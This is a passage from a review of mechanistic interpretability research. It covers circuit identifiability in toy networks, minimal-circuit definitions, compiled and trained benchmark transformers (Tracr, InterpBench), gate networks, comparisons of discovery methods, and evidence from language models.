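Suppose a researcher takes u = 0 to mean that x1 OR x2 is true, and v = 2 to mean that x1 AND x2 is true. Swapping either u or v alone passes all 16 tests. For instance, when u is swapped with (0,0) as the base and (0,1) as the source, u falls from 1 to 0, the sum rises to 1 and the output becomes 1, as the formula predicts. But w is identical to u and passes the same tests, so the researcher could place the OR in u alone or in w alone.

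Swapping both intermediate results at once reveals the mistake. With (0,1) as the base, replacing u and v with their values from (0,0) makes the formula predict 0, because OR is false, while the network still outputs 1, because w keeps its value from the base. Placing the OR in w alone fails in the same way, but placing it in u and w together passes every such test.

This stricter test would also reduce the choice in the trained network, where at most one of the two locations for the OR could pass, because each requires the other unit to have no effect on the output. The ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found is real under the tests they used, which are tests that the field uses, but some of it comes from swapping one intermediate result at a time. They suggest moving toward a fuller version of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of a network's internal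 states and to justify leaving any component out.

### Two pathways to one answer

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* isolates the problem of duplicate routes in an even smaller system. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a one-bit input X, and the output is Y = A OR B.

The four candidate circuits contain A, B, both or neither. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and compares its output with the full system's. In another test, the researcher sets one node of the full system to 1 while X is 0, which makes Y equal 1. The change has no effect on a circuit that leaves out that node, so the circuit wrongly outputs 0.

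| Circuit | Correct for both values of X | Correct when A is set to 1 | Correct when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No |
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three circuits pass the ordinary test: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Only an arbitrary preference could break this tie, because swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged. Intervening on single nodes leaves only the circuit with both nodes, which the preference for small circuits had ruled out.

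The paper calls this overdetermination, because each pathway is sufficient to produce the output. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where the explanations are so flexible that many fit the same observations, as can happen with a powerful probe. Restricting the allowed explanations, for example to simpler probes, helps with underspecification, but overdetermination requires more informative interventions.

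Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass them all. But in this example the researcher knew which nodes to change. Finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem in large networks, where a backup pathway may be active only on certain inputs.

### What counts as a minimal circuit

Researchers who report a "minimal" circuit may mean quite different things by it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings, using a toy network that combines six nodes by XOR:

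- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The nodes v2 and v3 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, so the network outputs x2. A circuit is correct if it also outputs x2 on every input when the nodes outside it are set to 0. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are correct, and the number that count as minimal depends on the definition:

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example | Circuits that qualify |
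|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks it | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v2, v4 | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer nodes | v1 | 1 |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 is locally minimal because removing v2 leaves nothing to cancel v3. It isn't subset-minimal, because the circuit still works when v2 and v3 are both removed. The circuit of v2 and v4 is subset-minimal because neither node can produce x2 without the other, even though v1 can produce x2 alone.

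The differences matter because a common way to find a circuit is to start with the whole network and remove one part at a time for as long as the output stays correct. Here that search removes v6 and then stops, because removing any one of the other five nodes breaks the circuit, so it returns all five even though one node would be enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. The XOR network violates this condition, because v1 is correct but v1 and v2 together are not. They also show that a stricter test is monotonic under certain conditions. This test requires the circuit's output to stay close to the full network's over a range of inputs, whatever values the removed parts take within a set range. Even then, the search may not reach the smallest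 circuit overall, which is much harder to find.

A circuit can also look small because the test was easy. In a digit classifier with 31 units, Hadad and colleagues found circuits averaging 12.6 units when they checked only sample images. Just 19 percent of these circuits still matched the classifier under all slight changes to the images. When they required a proof that each circuit matched under every such change, the circuits averaged 15.8 units, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

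The smallest circuit isn't necessarily the best account of the network. In the XOR network, replacing v2 with its value from an input with a different x1 flips the output, but the one-node circuit predicts no change. Only circuits that contain all of v1 to v5 correctly predict the effect of every such swap. The one-node circuit shows what would be enough to produce the output, but it is a poor account of how this network produces it.

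Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it has one more node.

### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind if several explanations work. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method of searching for variables along mixed directions. Critics warned that swapping values along such a direction can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, which would misrepresent its mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predict and control behaviour.

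An explanation can predict a system's behaviour without showing how to control it, though. In the two-pathway system, the circuit containing only A predicts Y for every X, but switching off A would not stop the output, because B would still produce it. A practical standard therefore rules out this explanation if explanations must also predict the effects of changing parts of the system, but not if they only have to predict its ordinary behaviour.

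A stronger claim, such as "this unit computes x1 OR x2", needs more than practical success. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that even someone who believes a network implements one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Without such evidence, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that passes. For the two-pathway system under the ordinary test, this would mean saying that either pathway is sufficient. This is harder to do for a network with 910,000 interpretations, unless someone first groups those that differ only in unimportant ways.

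Uniqueness, or at least agreement, matters most when other people have to rely on the explanation. Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that an audit is worth commissioning only if two competent auditors would reach the same conclusion. Mahale ran one circuit-finding library on a small language model under thousands of combinations of reasonable settings, then converted each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator. The statements differed in 73.2 percent of pairs. Of the two most common statements, one attributed the behaviour to early layers and the other attributed the same behaviour to late layers.

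Méloux and colleagues studied a slightly different problem from Mahale, who varied the search and the test, because identifiability concerns the ambiguity that remains after both are fixed. Agreeing on a standard would remove some of the disagreement, but fixing the most influential setting still left 59 percent of pairs in conflict. If auditors agreed on every setting, they might all report the same one of several valid circuits, which would hide the ambiguity. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found non-overlapping groups of neurons in language models that could each change the same answer.

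Another response is to ask whether two explanations really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this principle, `NOT R` and `S AND NOT R` would count as one interpretation under a test that uses only ordinary inputs, because any network that fits one also fits the other, but as two under a test that includes interventions.

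Sun and Toneva turn the principle into a measurement that compares the hidden activations of two networks and of variants that use the same algorithms. They tested it on six known algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its contents. On a scale where 1 means that two algorithms are indistinguishable by their activations, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The measurement can therefore separate major differences from minor ones without a description of the algorithms.

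For networks whose algorithm is unknown, however, Sun and Toneva create the variants by altering components outside the network's circuit, assuming this doesn't change the algorithm. They must first choose a circuit, and if the network has several valid ones, they may alter a component that another one depends on.

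## Networks built to have a known mechanism

A researcher who knows only the target graph can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the method or from the network. Building the network around a known mechanism reduces this doubt. Bates built networks for single gates by hand, but a compiler can build a whole transformer.

### Compiling a program into weights

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or symbols) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Attention layers and perceptron layers alternate, each adding to these lists. An attention layer moves information between positions, using one or more heads that each take a weighted average over positions. A perceptron layer works on each position separately. The programming language RASP has a matching kind of operation for each kind of layer.

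Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

- is_x = 1 if the token is x, and 0 otherwise
- prevs = for each position, select that position and all earlier ones
- frac_prevs = the average of is_x over the selected positions

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
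|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The output is a fraction, but the program gets there through a Boolean intermediate result, is_x. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
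3. Translate each node separately, turning operations on single positions into perceptron blocks and averages over selected positions into attention heads.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own place in the lists of numbers and connect the blocks.
6. Write out the weights.

The compiled network keeps 14 numbers per position: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for frac_prevs. A perceptron layer writes is_x, and an attention head in the next layer averages it. At position 3, for example, the head weights each of the first three positions by 1/3, so the values 1, 0 and 0 average to 1/3. The first and last layers are idle because Tracr always builds layers in pairs, with attention first.

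No trained network is this tidy, so Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the lists into fewer numbers. They used gradient descent to learn a single compression matrix and kept every other weight fixed. The example program still worked with six numbers per position instead of 14. A sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but even this small amount of training made the program an unreliable description of how the network worked. The network's layer outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The compiled version had used a separate number for each position a token could move to, while the compressed version seems to have stored the position as one number.

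### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that compiled networks differ too much from trained ones to be a fair test, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. InterpBench instead consists of 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to follow a given circuit. In 85 cases, the circuit comes from a Tracr program.

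Before training, the experimenters assign each variable in the program to a component of the new network. In the example, is_x goes to the perceptron in the first pair of layers and frac_prevs to one of the attention heads in the second pair. The remaining components have no assigned role. Training then combines three losses, using a base input and a source input:

- **Behaviour:** run the network on the base and penalize any difference from the correct output.
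- **Interchange:** pick a program variable and replace its value with the one from the source, both in the program and in the assigned component. Penalize any difference between the two outputs.
- **Strictness:** pick a component with no assigned role and replace its value with the one from the source. Penalize any difference from the correct output for the *base*.

Suppose the base is "xacx" and the source is "axxa". Replacing the base's is_x with the source's changes it from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 1, 0, so the output should become 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. A network that counted the x's without using the assigned perceptron would still return 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and the interchange loss would penalize it.

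The first two losses come from an earlier method. Gupta and colleagues added the third, the strictness loss, to penalize unassigned components that affect the output, which the first two losses allow. For example, suppose units a, b and c all hold x, and the output is 3a + b − c + 2. If a is the assigned unit, every swap of a gives the output that the program 3x + 2 predicts, because b and c cancel. But swapping b alone changes the output, so b is part of the mechanism even though the answer key leaves it out.

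Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they passed every swap of both kinds on the validation data. In a separate check, swapping any one unassigned component changed at most 9 percent of outputs, and usually none. Networks trained without the strictness loss often had unassigned components with large effects.

The known circuit is a less reliable answer key when many components change together. Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unassigned components with their average values at once, so that only the circuit responded to the input. On the 14 tasks with discrete answers, accuracy ranged from 63 to 100 percent. On the x-counting task, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original and 84 percent stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. They note that so many replacements can push a network outside its normal range. Some unassigned components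 might also compensate for one another. A later version of the training guards against this by swapping each unassigned component with probability one half in the same step.

The evidence that InterpBench networks are more realistic than compiled ones is good but limited. On the x-counting task, Gupta and colleagues compared each network's distribution of weight sizes with that of an ordinarily trained network, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for the compiled one. However, networks with the same distribution of weights can work in completely different ways. Another comparison used a circuit discovery method, at stricter and looser settings, to choose components to remove. Across these settings, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks after removal correlated at 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared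 with 0.57 for compiled networks.

### Networks made only of gates

A researcher can also restrict the network to logic gates and let training choose the gates and their connections. After training, the researcher can read the mechanism directly from the network, though it isn't known in advance.

*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* describes a network in which each node has probabilities for which two values it takes from the previous layer and which of the 16 possible two-input gates it applies. Gradient descent adjusts these probabilities. The paper proves that drawing one option for each choice always gives a valid Boolean circuit, and that a large enough network can produce any chosen Boolean function with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof doesn't show that training finds the right probabilities.

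In the experiments, which trained on complete truth tables, the gate network was slightly less accurate than ordinary perceptrons:

| | Gate network | Ordinary perceptrons |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with every row right | 97.1% | 98.7–99.9% |
| Units with at most two values, first hidden layer | 100% | about 10% |
| Units with at most two values, average over hidden layers | 100% | about 20% |

The shares in the last column are a poor guide to whether perceptrons reason in Boolean terms, though the paper takes the low values as a reason to doubt that they do. A unit that outputs 0 on every row passes the test although it computes nothing useful, and a unit can fail while doing exact logic.

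Two of the same researchers, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, use units of this second kind in a later paper, *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026). They compute the OR of several bits as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of bits that are 1. With three bits, the first unit takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second takes 0, 0, 1 and 2. The difference is exactly the OR, but each unit can take more than two values, so Ghoukasian and Kratsios certify small groups of units rather than single units.

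Their method learns a circuit from part of a truth table and only then turns it into a perceptron:

1. Start by predicting 0 for every row, and mark the training rows where the prediction is wrong.
2. For each input, find pairs of training rows that differ only in that input, and count how often exactly one of the two is marked.
3. Keep the few inputs with the highest rates. Group the training rows by their values on these inputs and take a majority vote in each group on whether to flip the prediction.
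4. Use Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic, to turn the votes into a compact formula.
5. XOR the formula with the current prediction, which flips the prediction wherever the formula gives 1. Mark the remaining errors and repeat.
6. Replace each gate in the finished circuit with ReLU units that compute it exactly.

The resulting perceptron was more accurate than one trained by gradient descent in four of 11 settings. These five settings show the range. In each, the function depends on eight of the inputs, and the accuracy is the share of test rows right:

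| Inputs | Training rows | Inputs used per correction | Compiled circuit | Trained ReLU perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 500 | 6 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100% |
| 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 20 | All 1,048,576 | 6 | 91.8% | 100% |

The large advantage in the second row comes from a setting in which the limit on inputs per correction equals the number of inputs that matter. The trained perceptron was not given this number. With 23 inputs, the method had too little data for step 2, because for each input, 4,000 random rows out of 8.4 million contain on average only about one pair that differs in that input alone. In the last row, the method was given the whole truth table and still got 8 percent of the test rows wrong. The certificate guarantees what the network computes but not that its answers are right, and Ghoukasian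 and Kratsios warn that further training can invalidate the certificate.

The pruning experiments couldn't settle how often a learned circuit matches the target graph. A researcher could measure this in gate networks by training many of them on one target graph and counting the matches, without needing a method to detect the circuit. However, the result would apply only to networks restricted to gates.

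### How discovery methods score

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main InterpBench networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC works backward from the output, testing each connection by intervention and removing it if the effect is below a threshold. Subnetwork probing learns a mask by gradient descent, much as Csordás and colleagues did. The mask can be over either components or connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A variant of EAP averages the gradients over several points between two inputs, so the estimate depends less on the slope at one point.

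Each method's score on a network is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. The table compares ACDC's scores with those of the other methods. The middle column gives the chance that a random ACDC score is higher than a random score of the other method, so 0.5 would mean no difference:

| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
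|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP with averaged gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |

Earlier comparisons relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, and they hadn't shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. A clear difference appeared across only 16 networks when their circuits were known. But Gupta and colleagues go too far in concluding from a non-significant difference across so few networks that EAP with averaged gradients is as good as ACDC.

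The ranking may also depend on how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap passed. Small gradients would handicap subnetwork probing and plain EAP, which rely on gradients, but not ACDC.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, reports a different ranking, with attribution and mask-learning methods ahead of other approaches to finding circuits. EAP is an attribution method, and subnetwork probing learns a mask. But the two benchmarks measure different things. MIB scores a circuit by how faithfully it reproduces the model's behaviour at a range of sizes, so a method could score well on it without finding the known correct connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable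 effects worked particularly well in a later competition on MIB.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit here won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. The small gradients weaken this argument, because a method might fail on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks. Success is also limited evidence, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can separate overlapping gates. Each network performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar", and ACDC generally found circuits more easily in those networks than in InterpBench's.

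### Can language models explain the components?

In June 2026, Khan, Kohli and colleagues, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language models can explain what each part of a circuit does once the circuit has been found. They used the original programs behind 84 InterpBench networks to write down the role of each of the 163 circuit components. A model might have read about a famous circuit during training, but it is unlikely to have read the answers for these obscure ones.

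The language model receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, then writes and runs its own experiments. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a role and tests the proposal with an intervention, with up to three attempts. On the x-counting network, Claude Sonnet 4.6 observed that the first perceptron's output was very different for x than for other tokens, and proposed that it detects x. It then swapped the perceptron's output between x and another token. The swap had 97 to 99 percent of the effect of changing the token itself, and the model correctly labelled the component an indicator.

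| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right label, out of five labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks correctly identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. The label is "mapper" for 72 of the 120 perceptron components and "aggregator" for 32 of the 43 attention components. Giving every component the more common label for its type would get 104 of 163 right, or 64 percent, without any experiments.

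A model can also get a high task score without understanding the circuit, because it can often infer the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same Claude model, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified as many tasks as the model did with the procedure, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four. The description scores are therefore the best measure of whether a model can explain components, and the highest is only 0.59. Two language models graded each description and the lower grade counted. This makes the scores somewhat strict, though they agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

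The three strongest models had more trouble testing a component's proposed role than proposing one. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that nearly all of these models' proposals followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were more often indirect or incomplete.

Khan and colleagues then tried the same procedure on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model. They had to work out the reference answers with their own interventions. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had the highest description score on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong.

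Results from a single circuit are weak evidence about which model is better in general, but they do show how Gemini goes wrong. Some of the ten components carry information about the answer even though the network barely depends on them, and Gemini often treated that information as a cause of the output. The benchmark gives models little chance to make this error because its questions cover only components of the known circuit. Adding components that carry the answer without affecting the output would test for this mistake, and the experimenters would still know the correct explanation.

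## Whether the findings hold in language models

Khan and colleagues had to work out their own reference answers for the Llama-3-8B circuit because nobody has a target graph for a network trained on ordinary text. Nobody can list all of such a network's inputs either. GPT-2, a small early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, so a circuit that works on every prompt in a sample could still fail on others.

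The behaviour is approximate as well. In indirect object identification, a common test task, a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A circuit usually counts as correct if it makes "Mary" more likely than "John". Guessing would be right half the time, and a circuit with a perfect score might still make a third word more likely than either name. Two circuits that get every row of a truth table right always give the same answers, but two language-model circuits that are each right on 90 percent of prompts can fail on different ones. Researchers disagree about what that means.

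### Whether related tasks share parts

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, came close to repeating the reuse experiments at a larger scale. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations and combinations of them. It saw no ordinary text, so it is a large toy model rather than a language model in the usual sense. Six of the operations change a single string:

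| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

They froze the weights and learned a mask for each operation, which either keeps an individual unit's output or replaces it with its average value. Csordás and colleagues had masked weights instead of outputs.

The copy circuit was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of its units. Each pair of the reverse, swap and shift circuits shared about 60 percent of the smaller circuit's units. The largest of the ten circuits kept 39 percent of all units, so random circuits of the same sizes would share at most about 39 percent. The overlap therefore seems greater than chance, although a fairer baseline would also match how many units each circuit keeps in each layer.

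However, overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of what they could do. The reverse, swap and shift circuits did worse on other tasks than most circuits. The repeat circuit got 90 percent of copy examples right, but the copy circuit couldn't do the repeat task. Averages over whole strings also hid failures. When tested on swap, the copy circuit scored 0.64 for matching the full network's output, where 1 is a perfect match, but it scored 0.01 at the positions where copy and swap give different answers.

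These results fit a network that repeats a string by reusing its copy mechanism, but they don't prove that it does. The instruction is part of the input, so the repeat circuit might contain enough units to follow the copy instruction too. Swapping the shared units' values between two inputs would be a stronger test, because we could predict how the repeated string should change if the network reuses its copy mechanism.

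Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every unit that was in either. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform the echo task, but their union got 78 percent of echo examples right. The union of the swap and reverse circuits got 33 percent of shift examples right. Merging could also reduce accuracy on a task that one of the circuits already performed well. The reverse circuit got 96 percent of reverse examples right by itself, but its union with the swap circuit got 45 percent.

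The 78 percent result is only limited evidence of composition, because a union just restores units to a network that could already echo. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, fed one subnetwork's output into another when they rebuilt a rule from parts. A control that added randomly chosen units instead of the reverse circuit's would show whether that circuit contributed anything in particular.

Much of the evidence from models trained on text concerns attention heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence. Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78 percent of their heads. Dutta and colleagues found that heads selected for one kind of reasoning step in Llama-2 7B kept over 90 percent accuracy on other kinds. But a shared head may not pass on the same information each time. Franco and colleagues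 found that a head in the circuit for indirect objects kept its general role while carrying different signals for different prompt templates.

So related tasks do share parts in larger models. But none of these studies repeats the double-addition test, so they don't show whether a language model learns the same operation twice or reuses a single copy on new inputs.

### Whether different circuits do the same job

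Méloux and colleagues could count the circuits in their XOR network. A circuit in the smallest GPT-2 is a selection from 32,491 connections among attention heads and perceptron layers, so researchers can only search for examples rather than count them all.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty on the connections they had found. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each got every prompt right with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use.

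Their other results suggest that the circuits are less separate than this. Removing the first circuit from the full network leaves 93 percent of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 percent, about the same as guessing. In the two-pathway example, B still produced the answer after A was removed. In this network, either the 96 shared connections are vital or the connections outside both circuits interfere with the second one.

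Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. With those 11 connections alone, the model got more than 90 percent of prompts right, and with just three of them it got 86.7 percent right.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three are not essential, because the full network keeps at least 99.8 percent accuracy after any one of them is removed. But removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31 percent, and no search that excluded all three reached 80 percent on the whole task. When Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names, searches did find good circuits without the three. For the task as a whole, this looks more like one small core that can be combined with many different components than like several independent mechanisms.

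Bayat Makou and colleagues found a shared core in a different task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They made separate sets of prompts for four bands of word frequency, plus a mixed set, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

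In the largest model, circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average overlap (IoU) of 38.5 percent, compared with 36.6 percent for circuits from different bands. This small but reliable difference does not appear to reflect specialization by word frequency, because connections that appeared for only one set of words helped 97 percent as much on the other sets. In every model but the smallest, the connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

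To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task whose first token selects one of two rules: copy an answer from the prompt, or recall a memorized one. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent and circuits for different rules by 21 percent, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests' success on this toy task makes the negative result for word frequency more credible, although two rules this different are easier to tell apart than two variants of one method.

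An interchange intervention gave weaker support. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the hidden values at the last position with those from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output changed to the other prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not both prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best in later layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the model may already have computed the answer. The models therefore seem to store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but they could still compute it in different ways.

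Mahale disputes that different circuits do the same job. Mahale's circuits, also for indirect objects in GPT-2, had a median overlap of 4 percent. Differences in size partly explain the low overlap. A third of the 7,561 circuits had ten connections and over a quarter had 10,000. A circuit with ten connections can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1 percent, even if the larger circuit contains all ten.

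The stronger argument concerns errors. Two circuits that did exactly the same job would fail on the same prompts. Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits each get 90 of 100 prompts right:

| Where the errors fall | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
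| On the same ten prompts | 90 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| Independently of each other | 81 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| Never on the same prompt | 80 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 |

Mahale's circuits agreed on 60 percent of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even as accuracy rose from 51 to 95 percent. Circuits with 51 percent accuracy are barely better than guessing and can't count as alternative mechanisms for the task, so the more accurate circuits are better evidence for Mahale's case.

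Bayat Makou and colleagues had found much the same pattern. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. They take this to mean that errors vary from one extraction to the next rather than with word frequency.

The two papers therefore disagree more about what counts as the same job than about the data. Circuits with a kappa near zero aren't interchangeable on individual prompts, and Mahale is right that this matters for an audit. But they could still share a mechanism, because cutting different connections from one mechanism can disturb it in different ways and produce unrelated errors. Kappa also requires testing both circuits on the same prompts. Mahale's random seed determined the sample of prompts, so comparing circuits across seeds would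 push kappa toward zero unless they were all tested on a common set.

Yavuz studied groups of units instead of connections. The question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" has an intermediate answer, Simba, and a final answer, Scar. For each such question, Yavuz selected 12 units and gave them the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random units in the same way never had this effect.

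Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each reverse the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference for the right answer was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight.

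The units' effects roughly add up, which would produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 units lowers the preference by 1. If the preference starts at 2.5, any three units reverse it, so the 12 can be split into four separate groups that each reverse it. If it starts at 6.5, reversing it takes seven units, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Separate groups that each change the answer may therefore be parts of one mechanism, and whether they exist depends partly on how close the model was to giving a different answer.

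As in the XOR network, several circuits in language models pass the usual tests for one behaviour. But none of these studies shows a model using two different algorithms for the same task. The XOR result is closer to this than its count of 45,543 interpretations suggests, because the main doubt there was also about where the algorithm was located.

### Whether each unit has one job

Patil and colleagues assigned each unit to a single module. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire defended a related idea for language models in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Yavuz describes an example from the essay, in which removing 18 units associated with *The Lion King* from Qwen3-32B made the model answer a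 riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random units from the same layers.

Saha and colleagues argue that modules often lie along directions that mix many units. To look for such directions in language models, they learned a linear map with one set of directions for grammar and another for meaning. The map brings sentences with the same grammatical template but different words close together along the grammar directions, and paraphrases close together along the meaning directions. They then checked whether each sentence's nearest neighbours along each set shared its grammar or its meaning, as intended. They report that grammar and meaning separate this way even though both involve the same units.

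This test is weaker than the double dissociation used on recurrent networks. Like a probe, a nearest-neighbour test shows what information can be read from the hidden values, so directions for grammar could pass even if the model's later layers ignored them. The training also pushed the two kinds of information apart. Running the same procedure on an untrained model would show how much of the separation comes from the procedure itself.

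The two views can both be true, because Cammarata describes what a unit does and Saha and colleagues ask which units a function needs. In the seven-unit code for ANDs, each unit has the simple job of adding up four inputs and responding when at least two are 1. Each unit also contributes to six ANDs, so a unit that is easy to describe can still belong to more than one module.

A second experiment by Yavuz gives a reason for caution about ablation evidence like the Lion King example. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 chosen units to zero weakened the preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing random units had practically no effect. But replacing the chosen units' values with their values from questions about other capitals also had practically no effect, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The preference depended on the units, but Yavuz found no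 evidence that they carried information about the particular capital. The result does not refute Goodfire's finding, because Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 units, but it is a reason to run the same check on them.

In language models, there is now more support for the assumption that a unit has one main role, but not for the assumption that it belongs to one module. The alternative is that modules lie along mixed directions, which a causal test has supported in recurrent networks but not yet in language models.

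### Whether methods that pass on toy models keep working

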